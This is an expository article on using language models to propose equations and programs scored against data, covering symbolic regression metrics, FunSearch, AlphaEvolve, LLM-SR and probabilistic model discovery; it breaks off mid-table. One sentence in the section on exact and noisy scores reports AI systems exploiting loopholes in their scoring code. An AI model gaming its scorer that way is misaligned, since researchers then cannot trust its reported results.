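# Language models that propose equations and programs to explain measured data

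## What does it mean for a model to propose a formula and for data to score it?

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements when both the form of the formula and its constants are unknown. In ordinary regression, a person picks the form, such as a straight line, and a computer works out only the constants, such as the line's slope and height. Scientists searched for formulas by hand long before there were computers. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) recount in *AI Feynman* that Johannes Kepler spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the data for Mars before finding that its orbit was an ellipse.

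Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write candidate formulas or short programs. Separate software then checks each candidate against the data. The data may be readings from a physics experiment, recordings of brains or behaviour, or numbers from inside another neural network. In the last case, the formula is meant to explain part of an AI system.

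A person describes the data in a prompt, giving the meaning of the variables, a sample of the numbers, or both. The language model generates several candidate formulas with their constants left blank. A numerical optimizer fills in the constants so that each candidate comes as close to the data as its form permits. Other software then scores each fitted candidate by its remaining error. The best candidates go into the next prompt with their scores and a request for better ones, and the cycle repeats until the fit is good enough or the budget runs out.

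The language model is the proposer, which suggests a candidate formula or program. The scorer is the procedure that tests the candidate against data and returns a number. Many papers call it an evaluator or a verifier. A candidate with blank constants is called a skeleton. A candidate's score on a given dataset does not depend on who proposed it or why, so the same formula or program gets the same score whether it came from a lucky guess or careful inference.

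### Four data points

Suppose x takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the measurements of y are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The proposer offers two skeletons, a·x + b and a·log x + b, where log is the natural logarithm. The optimizer looks for the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. It finds y = 0.278x − 0.001 for the line and y = 1.001 log x − 0.001 for the logarithm.

The simplest measure of what remains is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and measurement. It depends on the units, though. Record y in centimetres instead of metres, and the same fit has an error 10,000 times as large. Researchers therefore divide by the spread of the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 test problems for equation discovery, define the normalized mean squared error (NMSE) as

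NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a measurement, ŷᵢ the formula's prediction for it, and ȳ the average of all the measurements. An NMSE of 0 is a perfect fit. At 1 the formula does no better than someone who guesses the average every time, and a bad enough formula goes above 1. The NMSE is thus the share of the variance that the formula leaves unexplained, and the familiar R² is 1 minus that share. For the line the two sums are 0.193 and 2.408, which gives an NMSE of 0.080, or about 8%. The logarithm leaves less than a thousandth of one percent, no more than the rounding of y to two decimals would produce.

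Papers define the term differently. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression*, Merler, Haitsiukevich and colleagues (2024) divide by the sum of the squared measurements instead of by their spread around the average. By that definition the same line has an error of 0.029, so it looks almost three times as good. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

Between x = 1 and x = 8 the two fitted candidates are close. At x = 6 they differ by 0.13, which noise in the measurements could easily hide. At x = 64 the line predicts about 17.8 and the logarithm 4.16, so a single measurement there would decide between them. This is why researchers use held-out data, which are measurements kept out of the search and used only to test its result. Held-out data that come from outside the range or kind on which the candidate was fitted are called out-of-distribution data, and they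 are usually the harder test.

When researchers know the true formula, as they do for problems they construct themselves, they can also check whether the proposed formula has the same form, whatever its constants. LLM-SRBench calls this symbolic accuracy. The two checks can give different results. The line fits the data fairly well but has the wrong form, while a formula with the correct form but badly fitted constants would fit poorly.

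A third candidate, a cubic polynomial, shows why error alone makes a poor score. It has four constants and passes exactly through all four points, so its error is zero, but at x = 64 it predicts roughly 2,400. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through any N points with different x values, and *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) uses this case to illustrate overfitting.

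The scorer has to penalize complexity. The usual measure is the number of nodes in the formula when it is written as a tree, with one node for each operation, variable and constant. The formula for a line, ax + b, has five nodes: the plus sign, the multiplication sign, a, x and b.

| Candidate | Nodes | Variance left unexplained | Prediction at x = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a·x + b | 5 | 8% | 17.8 |
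| a·log x + b | 6 | under 0.001% | 4.16 |
| cubic, ((a·x + b)·x + c)·x + d | 13 | 0 | about 2,400 |

None of the three formulas beats another on both accuracy and simplicity, since every gain in accuracy requires more nodes. Candidates that each have the best accuracy for their complexity form the Pareto front, a term used in *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) and by most of the field. A reader quickly notices the second row, where one more node removes nearly all the error, but software needs a rule to select it. Merler and colleagues add a term for fit, 1/(1 + NMSE), to a term for brevity, λ·exp(−C/30), where C is the number of nodes and λ sets the weight given to brevity. On these four points, the logarithm scores higher than the line for any λ below about 1 and lower above that.

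Desmond objects that nothing justifies one such rate over another. His alternative is the minimum description length principle, which adds the information needed to write down a formula to the information needed to correct its errors, and selects the formula with the smallest total. Describing the structure of a formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k·log n, and its constants add to that. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, instead lets the user define complexity. He argues that a simple expression is one its reader can interpret, and that a dilogarithm is familiar in particle physics but very unusual in fluid dynamics. Both have a point, but choosing the measure of complexity freely lets the researcher influence which formula is selected.

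### The search before language models

Scoring a formula takes little computation, but finding one worth scoring is hard because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) counted the formulas of at most ten nodes that can be built from one variable, constants, inversion, powers and the four operations of arithmetic. They found 5.2 million valid expressions, of which 134,234 remained after they removed duplicates. Desmond estimates that a full run at this size takes about 200 hours of processor time, and expects that even far greater computing power would raise the limit by about one node at most.

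Until recently, most programs therefore searched by imitating natural selection. They start with a population of random formulas, discard those that fit badly, and breed from the rest, either by mutation (such as replacing a plus with a times or deleting a branch) or by crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. Cranmer's PySR, a widely used open-source program, draws twelve formulas at random, usually picks the fittest, mutates a copy, and replaces the oldest formula in the population with it. Every so often, it simplifies all the formulas and runs an optimizer on their constants. It doesn't simplify at every step because some good formulas are reached through useless ones. Simplifying x·x − x·x would reduce it to zero, but one more mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y. At the end, the user gets the best formula found at each level of complexity.

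Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, instead looks first for regularities common in physics formulas, such as matching units on both sides. It trains a neural network to fill the gaps between data points, then uses the network to test, for example, whether the formula depends on two variables only through their difference. If so, the program replaces the pair with one variable, which simplifies the problem. In this way, it splits Newton's law of gravitation, which has nine input variables, into two pieces that polynomial fitting can solve. The program recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while previously available software recovered 71.

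A third approach gives up most of the search. The user lists candidate terms, and a regression selects the few needed to fit the data. Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, point out that if the list is too short, the true equation may not be in it, and if it is too rich, the search becomes intractable. A fixed library is such a list, made of standard mathematical terms chosen without a language model or any knowledge of what the variables mean. It is also a useful control, because if it does as well as a language model, the language model's knowledge has added little.

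Random search can miss even a short formula. Desmond ran five established programs on data from a bell curve, a function that needs only seven nodes. One program found it, in a longer form with eleven nodes, and the other four returned approximations. This was a single dataset, and Desmond is an author of the exhaustive method that performed best in the comparison, but the result shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no simple formula exists.

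### What a language model adds

Genetic search manipulates symbols without using what they stand for. A chemist who is told that x is the pressure of a gas and y is the amount that sticks to a surface will think of curves that level off. A language model trained on chemistry texts will often propose such curves too. A proposer's prior is the preference for certain formulas that it has from training, before it receives the measured data.

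Sharlin and Josephson (2024), in *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models*, first asked GPT-4 for complete equations. GPT-4 wrote correct code for fitting the constants, but it made up the constants in its answer, and they did not match the code's actual output. Sharlin and Josephson then asked GPT-4 only for equation skeletons and used SciPy, a standard numerical library, to fit the constants. Their code computed each candidate's error and node count and included the list in the next prompt. This loop rediscovered the Langmuir equation, q = c₁p/(c₂ + p), from experimental data.

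GPT-4 also copied the example formulas included in the prompt to illustrate the syntax, and it proposed x + c₁ and x − c₁ as different formulas, although they are equivalent once an optimizer fits c₁. The method did not outperform established programs on more complex targets. These results come from models that are now old, but the same division of labour is still in use. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the same loop with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as proposers and PySR as the baseline.

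In many of these systems, the proposer writes its skeletons as small Python functions. Examples include LLM-SR, which Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) built for scientific equations, and FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs in mathematics. The prior creates a risk of recitation, in which the proposer produces a known formula from memory instead of inferring it from the data. One countermeasure is semantic blinding, which hides variable names and problem descriptions from the proposer.

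### What there is to measure inside a neural network

A neural network consists of many units, or neurons, each of which does simple arithmetic on numbers from earlier units and outputs one number, its activation for a given input. Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, whereas in a brain they can record only a sample of the cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers record, change or replace activations while the network runs.

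Current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer adds to this list, and the network uses the final list to score every token that might come next. Researchers can run a few thousand tokens of text through the network and record one neuron's activation at each token. This gives a table of text and activations, like the table of x and y above, and a proposer can look for a rule that computes the activation from the text.

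Single neurons are often poor units to study because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this. The usual explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore also study features. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, which is roughly how far the point lies along that direction. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions out of a long list.

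Attention heads are the components of a transformer that set how much each token draws on each other token. For every token, a head computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of the others and converts the matches into weights between 0 and 1. For a text of n tokens, these weights form an n-by-n grid called the head's attention pattern, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and softmax makes each row add up to 1. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A well-known type of head, the induction head, attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", which helps the network predict that "Sally" comes next.

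*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) scores a predicted grid against a real one using intersection over union. The score is the sum of the smaller of the two weights in each cell, divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical grids score 1. If a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens and the candidate predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

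### Formulas, programs and descriptions in words

A formula such as a·log x + b suits a quantity that varies smoothly with another. The induction head is awkward to write as a formula, but a program can describe it in a few lines. The program looks for an earlier copy of the current token and, if it finds one, puts all the weight on the token after it. One could also describe the head in words, as "looks at what came next the last time". An interpretability agent, a language model that designs and runs its own experiments on a network to explain it, can report its findings in any of these forms.

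A computer can execute a formula or a program, which returns a definite output for a given input. The scorer compares that output with the measurement without human judgement. Researchers can also run a stronger test by replacing a component of the network with a surrogate, a formula or program that imitates the component's outputs, and checking whether the network still works. Hayes and colleagues give this as a main reason for preferring programs to descriptions, which can't replace a component.

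A description yields predictions only when a reader interprets it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises it. GPT-4 reads the five text excerpts on which a neuron is most active and writes a description of the neuron. GPT-4 then uses only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes the same procedure among its metrics, with Google's Gemini Flash as the reader. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists four families of metrics for descriptions, three of which rely on a language model to simulate activations, to judge examples, or to write or label them.

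A low score may therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the reader misunderstood it. A high score can hide vagueness, because the reader fills in what the description leaves open. Correlation is also more lenient than the NMSE because it ignores scale. Guesses that are all half the true activation still correlate perfectly. Someone who turns the description "responds to place names" into a program has to decide whether Jordan is a country or a basketball player, and the score then applies to the program, including that decision.

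## How does evolutionary search over programs work?

The simplest version of the loop keeps the best candidate and prompts the proposer to improve it. This method, called hill climbing, gets stuck when every small change lowers the score, even if a quite different program would score higher. Evolutionary search keeps a large collection of programs, including some mediocre ones, and builds new candidates from several of them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and most later systems follow its design.

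### The fixed frame and the function that changes

The main test of FunSearch was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, where 3 and 6 also count as zero. If each list is treated as a point, this means that no three points lie on a line. The goal is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 2 there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many for a computer to try every possible set.

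In FunSearch, a person writes a short program that builds a set, and the language model rewrites one function inside it rather than writing out the set itself. That function, `priority`, is the only part that evolves, and it gives each list a priority. The program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority, skipping any list that would complete a line, until nothing more fits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the fixed part of the program a skeleton, but "frame" is a better word here because the fixed part has no blank constants.

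Because the frame skips every list that would break the rule, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one. FunSearch starts from a function that gives every list the same priority. If ties go to whichever list comes first in counting order, the frame picks exactly the lists that contain no 2. There are 2ⁿ of these (64 for n = 6 and 256 for n = 8), and building a larger set requires a priority function that puts the lists in a better order.

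The frame also limits the search, since FunSearch can't find a set that no priority order would produce. Romera-Paredes and colleagues still got better results with a frame than without one, because the model didn't use samples to rewrite routine code and had fewer chances to break it.

### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the function from its database and puts the lower-scoring one first. It renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, adds the first line of an empty `priority_v2`, and sends this to the language model, which completes the code. The numbering makes the missing function look like the next in a series of improvements. Two examples worked better than one, and more than two added little.

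The scorer puts the new function into the frame and runs the program for each value of n the researchers chose. It discards programs that crash, take too long or return something invalid. For the rest, it records the size of each cap set and combines the sizes into one score, such as their average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a fast Google model trained on code, and drew about a million samples. They typically had 15 processes generating functions and 150 processors testing them.

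The database is divided into separate populations, or islands, so that several searches run side by side. In a single population, the descendants of one early success can crowd out all other programs. FunSearch takes both examples in a prompt from the same island and adds the new program to that island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, which gives the new search a better start.

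Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input, so a thousand trivial variants of one idea count as one group. It chooses group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 256 and 260, FunSearch picks the better one about 2.7 times as often at T = 4 and about 55 times as often at T = 1. The temperature falls as the island fills up and jumps back to its starting value at regular intervals, so the search alternates between refining its best programs and exploring others. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs have a better chance.

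### What FunSearch found

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached it.

FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. The capacity measures this growth and is defined as the upper limit of cₙ^(1/n), where cₙ is the size of the largest cap set for a given n. FunSearch found a set of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones, which raised the proven lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and reached 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after people had understood the first program. The best upper bound is 2.756, still far above the lower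 bound.

One reason to search over programs, even when the goal is an object, is that a short program can be easier to learn from than the object it generates. The set behind the final bound has 237,984 vectors, and a reader would learn little from looking at them, but a few lines of code generate the whole set.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced FunSearch with a more general system, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare the two systems roughly as follows.

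| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that evolves | one Python function, 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Language model | small; larger ones gave no benefit | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro; better ones help |
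| Prompt | earlier programs | also test results, instructions and literature |
| Scores | one | several |

In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks of code that may change. The language model usually returns edits instead of a new file. Each edit contains the exact lines to remove and their replacement, which ordinary software swaps in. Gemini Flash produces many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini Pro contributes occasional better ones. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve can run short tests first and run longer ones only on candidates that pass.

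Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt leads to more varied proposals. To encourage variety, the database also combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each type.

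For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object, whereas FunSearch would have evolved a rule for constructing it. Each program received the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large gains from a random start could therefore be replaced later by programs that were good at fine adjustments.

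AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, and that repeated use is what makes such a method valuable. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

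### Do the successors need all this machinery?

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, although Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes it as a product for outside users. Open versions soon followed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) treats one of them, OpenEvolve, as the reference implementation. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) is designed to use fewer samples. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns during the run which of several language models to use. *CodeEvolve* (2025) combines islands with models that anyone can download. It matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and beats OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with equal budgets. GEPA feeds written lessons from earlier attempts back to the model, and EvoX changes the search strategy during the run.

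In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether evolutionary search beats simply asking the model many times. One baseline draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. With $20 per problem, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of 9 mathematical problems, and the second did so on 6. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts mean little, but they found no clear advantage for ShinkaEvolve.

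Novikov and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about AlphaEvolve. When they gave the model the same initial program every time, results got worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached a kissing number of 593, while with a $20 budget both baselines stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and the findings may differ because selection matters most in long searches, where each improvement builds on the last.

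How a person sets up the problem can matter more than either. In one problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual advice, but in only one of three without it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led it to valid solutions.

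Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four open systems and found that about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines deleted earlier in its ancestry. The most common edit was a change to a numerical setting. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard optimizer tune the settings, with only 24 trials for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the run's final result. Much of the late progress therefore came from fitting constants. When programs are written as skeletons with blank constants, an optimizer does this fitting from the start.

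In *AUTOMODEL*, Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026) use a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, instead of a dedicated evolutionary system. They give the agent written instructions for setting up a scorer, fitting a baseline and sending parallel agents to try different ideas. They don't claim that this outperforms the specialised systems.

### Exact scores and noisy scores

A cap set is easy to check. Any two lists determine the third that would complete a line, so for a set of 512 lists a computer looks up 130,816 possible third members and confirms that none is in the set. This check establishes the set's size even though 136 other runs failed and the search had no theory of cap sets. In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve's scorer rounds the numbers to whole or half values before checking them, so a small numerical error can't make a wrong answer look correct. These scores are reliable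 only if the code that computes them is sound, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI systems exploited loopholes in their scoring code.

An explanation of measured data has no such check. Its error on the sample partly reflects chance features of that sample, and a long search will find candidates that happen to fit them. Suppose 1,000 formulas all have a true error of 1.00, and chance shifts each measured error independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The lowest measured error will then be around 0.84. If the search continues to a million such formulas, the lowest will be around 0.76, even though every formula's true error is still 1.00.

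FunSearch's other main application, online bin packing, falls between these cases. A program must put each item into a bin as it arrives, without knowing what comes next, and use as few bins as possible. The bins can be counted exactly for any given sequence, but the aim is a rule that works on new sequences. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore evolved the rule on one set of generated sequences and tested it on others. On the benchmark with the longest sequences, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.94% for the common best-fit rule, even though it had been evolved only on short sequences. Novikov and colleagues likewise evolved a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after its introduction confirmed the benefit.

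Without such a test, the winning program can perform worse than its search score suggests. Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that chain several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems, and scored each program on three noisy passes through the questions. The selected programs were much less accurate on new questions, and all did worse than a simple majority vote among the model's answers. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on the organisers' private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points during the search, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score also rose.

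A penalty for complexity reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Virgolin and colleagues use a score with such a penalty to choose among formulas on the fitted data, but they still require a final check on data the search hasn't used, because the penalty doesn't account for how many formulas were compared. If the researcher resumes the search after seeing the result, that check no longer counts as independent evidence. In one of their case studies, agents searched for a formula for how common galaxies of each mass are. Formulas were scored by description length, measured in nats, a unit of information. The best formula the agents found had 19 operators, too many for an exhaustive search, and beat the leading published formula by 36.5 and 15.7 nats on two versions of the data. Refitting the published formula would reduce the first margin by 14 nats. Both versions come from the same galaxy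 survey, so their agreement is weaker support than a second survey would provide.

### Proposals as samples from a distribution

Noisy data raise a further difficulty, since several different programs may explain them about equally well. A search that returns one winner hides this. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, therefore aim to estimate how probable each program is, given the data. By Bayes' rule,

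p(m | x) ∝ p(x | m) · p(m)

where m is a program and x the data. Here p(m) is the proposer's prior, expressed as a probability. The likelihood, p(x | m), is the probability that m would produce the data that were observed. Their product, once scaled so that the total over all programs is 1, is the posterior.

Most programs have unknown constants θ. Ordinary fitting uses the best values, whereas the likelihood here averages over all plausible ones:

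p(x | m) = ∫ p(x | m, θ) p(θ) dθ

The average penalizes needless flexibility. The cubic in the four-point example fits perfectly at only one setting of its constants and misses the points at nearly all others, so its average is low.

No computer can work through every possible program. Wahl and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which represents a distribution by a population of weighted samples. In their system, ModelSMC, each sample is a program that simulates the process under study. One round has three steps:

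1. If a few programs hold most of the weight, ModelSMC draws a new population in which heavy programs tend to appear several times and light ones disappear.
2. It copies some programs unchanged. For each of the others, the language model writes a revision, using the program's ancestors and comments on how they performed.
3. It runs each new program at many settings of its constants, estimates from the outputs how probable the real data are, and uses this likelihood as the new weight.

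This works much like FunSearch, whose selection rule picks programs in proportion to their likelihood if the score s is the log-likelihood and T is 1. The difference is that log-likelihoods, combined with priors, give the programs' relative probabilities. When two programs have equal priors and their log-likelihoods differ by 2, the better one is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. If they are the only candidates, the better one has a probability of 88% and the other 12%, whereas hill climbing would report only the better one.

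Wahl and colleagues tried this on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electrical spikes of a nerve cell. They used ModelSMC with ten recordings from real cells to find which ion channels to add to the model. Ten runs produced 1,445 programs. Programs with the M-type current, a slow potassium current, ranked first in nine runs, while several choices for a second channel received similar support. A single best program would not have shown that the second channel was uncertain.

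ModelSMC did not find better-fitting programs. A version of FunSearch that also used likelihoods did about as well on the nerve-cell task. A simplified ModelSMC that kept revising a single program had the best median score on all three tasks. This version was the closest in the comparison to hill climbing. Replacing the likelihood with squared error made no clear difference. The case for the probabilistic account is therefore that it estimates uncertainty.

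Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population approaches the true posterior as it grows without limit, if the likelihoods are exact and the language model can produce every program the posterior allows. In practice, ModelSMC estimates the likelihoods and bases its proposals on earlier attempts, and it wrote only about 150 new programs per run on the nerve-cell task. In a test without a language model, the true model was one of 20 fixed candidates and came to dominate the population. This supports the selection step but does not test the proposals. A program that the language model never writes gets no weight, however well it would fit, and the weights of the others partly reflect an unstated prior.

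## How are proposed equations fitted and improved?

LLM-SR applies FunSearch's design to measured data and adds an optimizer that fits the constants in each candidate equation. Shojaee and colleagues built it using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, to propose the equations. Each later system below keeps the same basic loop and changes one part of it.

### One iteration of LLM-SR

One test problem is a simulated oscillator, which behaves like a weight on an unusual spring while an outside force pushes it. The data give the position x and velocity v at many times t, and the goal is to find a formula for the acceleration.

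The prompt contains a description of the problem and the variables in words, and an instruction to write a function that respects the variables' physical meaning. It also contains the code that will fit and score the function, and earlier equations written as Python functions. At the start, the only earlier equation is a linear formula. As in FunSearch, the prompt ends with the first line of a new function for the language model to complete.

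The model writes four skeletons per prompt. One might be p₀·sin(p₁t) − p₂v³ − p₃xv, where each p is a constant with no value yet. LLM-SR allows at most ten constants and discards any function that crashes or takes longer than 30 seconds.

An optimizer then finds values for the constants. LLM-SR normally uses BFGS, a standard method that starts from a guess, calculates the slope of the error with respect to each constant, and changes the constants to reduce the error. It uses the change in slope between steps to set the size of the next step, and stops when the slope is nearly zero. The score is the negative mean squared error, so higher is better.

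LLM-SR keeps its equations in ten separate groups, called islands, and draws two for each prompt, much as FunSearch does. A new equation enters an island only if it beats the best one there. A run takes about 2,500 iterations and produces about 10,000 equation skeletons. Shojaee and colleagues ran the established search programs for more than two million iterations.

The true formula for this oscillator is 0.3 sin t − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·exp(0.5x). LLM-SR recovered the first three terms exactly but wrote the last one as 5(1 − exp(x)). The two versions have the same power series up to x² and differ by only 1% at x = 0.5. At x = 4, LLM-SR's version would be almost twice as large as the true term, but x stays roughly between −2 and 2 in the simulation. The out-of-distribution data came from a different stretch of time in the same simulation, so they included no displacements that large, and the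 formula passed with an error of 0.004% of the variance.

### What each part contributes

Shojaee and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the search on this oscillator with GPT-3.5. The figures are normalized mean squared errors (NMSE).

| Version | Same range as fitted data | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full LLM-SR | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
| One island, always showing the best equations | 0.000006 | 0.0008 |
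| One-line formulas instead of programs | 0.00003 | 0.004 |
| No description of the problem | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| No feedback from earlier attempts | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Model writes the constants itself | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PySR, for comparison | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Removing the problem description made the error within the fitted range about 220 times as large, and removing the program form made it about 150 times as large. Both versions still fit almost perfectly and beat PySR. Removing the feedback or the optimizer increased the error much more. A version of FunSearch adapted to the same task had an even higher error, 0.72. On this problem, the feedback loop and the numerical fitting mattered more than the model's prior knowledge of oscillators.

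The description mattered more on a simulated problem about bacterial growth, where the formula depends on temperature, acidity, food and population. LLM-SR had an out-of-distribution error of 0.004 with Mixtral and 0.026 with GPT-3.5 on this problem, while every established program had an error above 1. LLM-SR's lead was less consistent than the paper claims. On the oscillator above, its error with Mixtral was 0.003, about fifteen times PySR's.

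### Feedback from errors and from concepts

In ICSR, the system of Merler and colleagues, the prompt lists up to 40 of the data points but doesn't describe the problem. The model first suggests a set of starting formulas from these points. In each of up to 50 later rounds, it receives the five best formulas so far with their errors and proposes five new ones. The errors include the penalty for length, so the model also gets feedback on formulas that are too long. The optimizer runs five times on each formula, from different random starting values, to reduce the risk of a poor fit.

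Merler and colleagues tested ICSR on four standard collections of formulas with one or two variables. On average, its formulas explained 99.3% of the variance and had 6.7 nodes. The best competing program, uDSR, was equally accurate but needed 20 nodes. These averages leave out the worst 5% of each method's predictions, which hides occasional large errors. The tests also provide little evidence about problems with many variables, where 40 points cover the possible inputs very thinly.

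In LaSR, which Grayeli and colleagues introduced in 2024, the language model also looks for what the good formulas have in common and writes it down as short concepts, such as "exponential decay", to use in later proposals. Most systems of this kind leave all the rewriting to the language model, but LaSR combines the model's suggestions with genetic steps like PySR's. A concept can carry over to formulas that share no code with the original, but it is harder to test because the scorer evaluates only the formulas it influences. In comparisons by two other groups, LaSR fitted the data less well than LLM-SR, though both comparisons used small models and tight budgets.

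### A score for each term

An overall error shows how badly an equation fits but gives no hint of which part to change. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, score each term separately. Their system, IGSR, builds every equation as a weighted sum,

f(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + …

The language model writes the terms ψ, such as x·log x, and linear regression finds the weights w. The influence of term j is the rise in mean squared error when its weight becomes zero and the other weights stay as they are:

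Δⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + wⱼψⱼ(xᵢ))² − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²

Here rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the full equation's error at point i. IGSR uses validation data, held out from the regression that finds the weights, to compute the influence.

Suppose the fitted equation is f(x) = 2x − 0.05x² + 4/x, and the validation measurements at x = 1, 2 and 4 are 6.0, 6.1 and 8.9.

| Term set to zero | Predictions | Mean squared error | Influence |
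| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5.95, 5.80, 8.20 | 0.19 | |
| 2x | 3.95, 1.80, 0.20 | 32.79 | 32.60 |
| −0.05x² | 6.00, 6.00, 9.00 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| 4/x | 1.95, 3.80, 7.20 | 8.19 | 8.00 |

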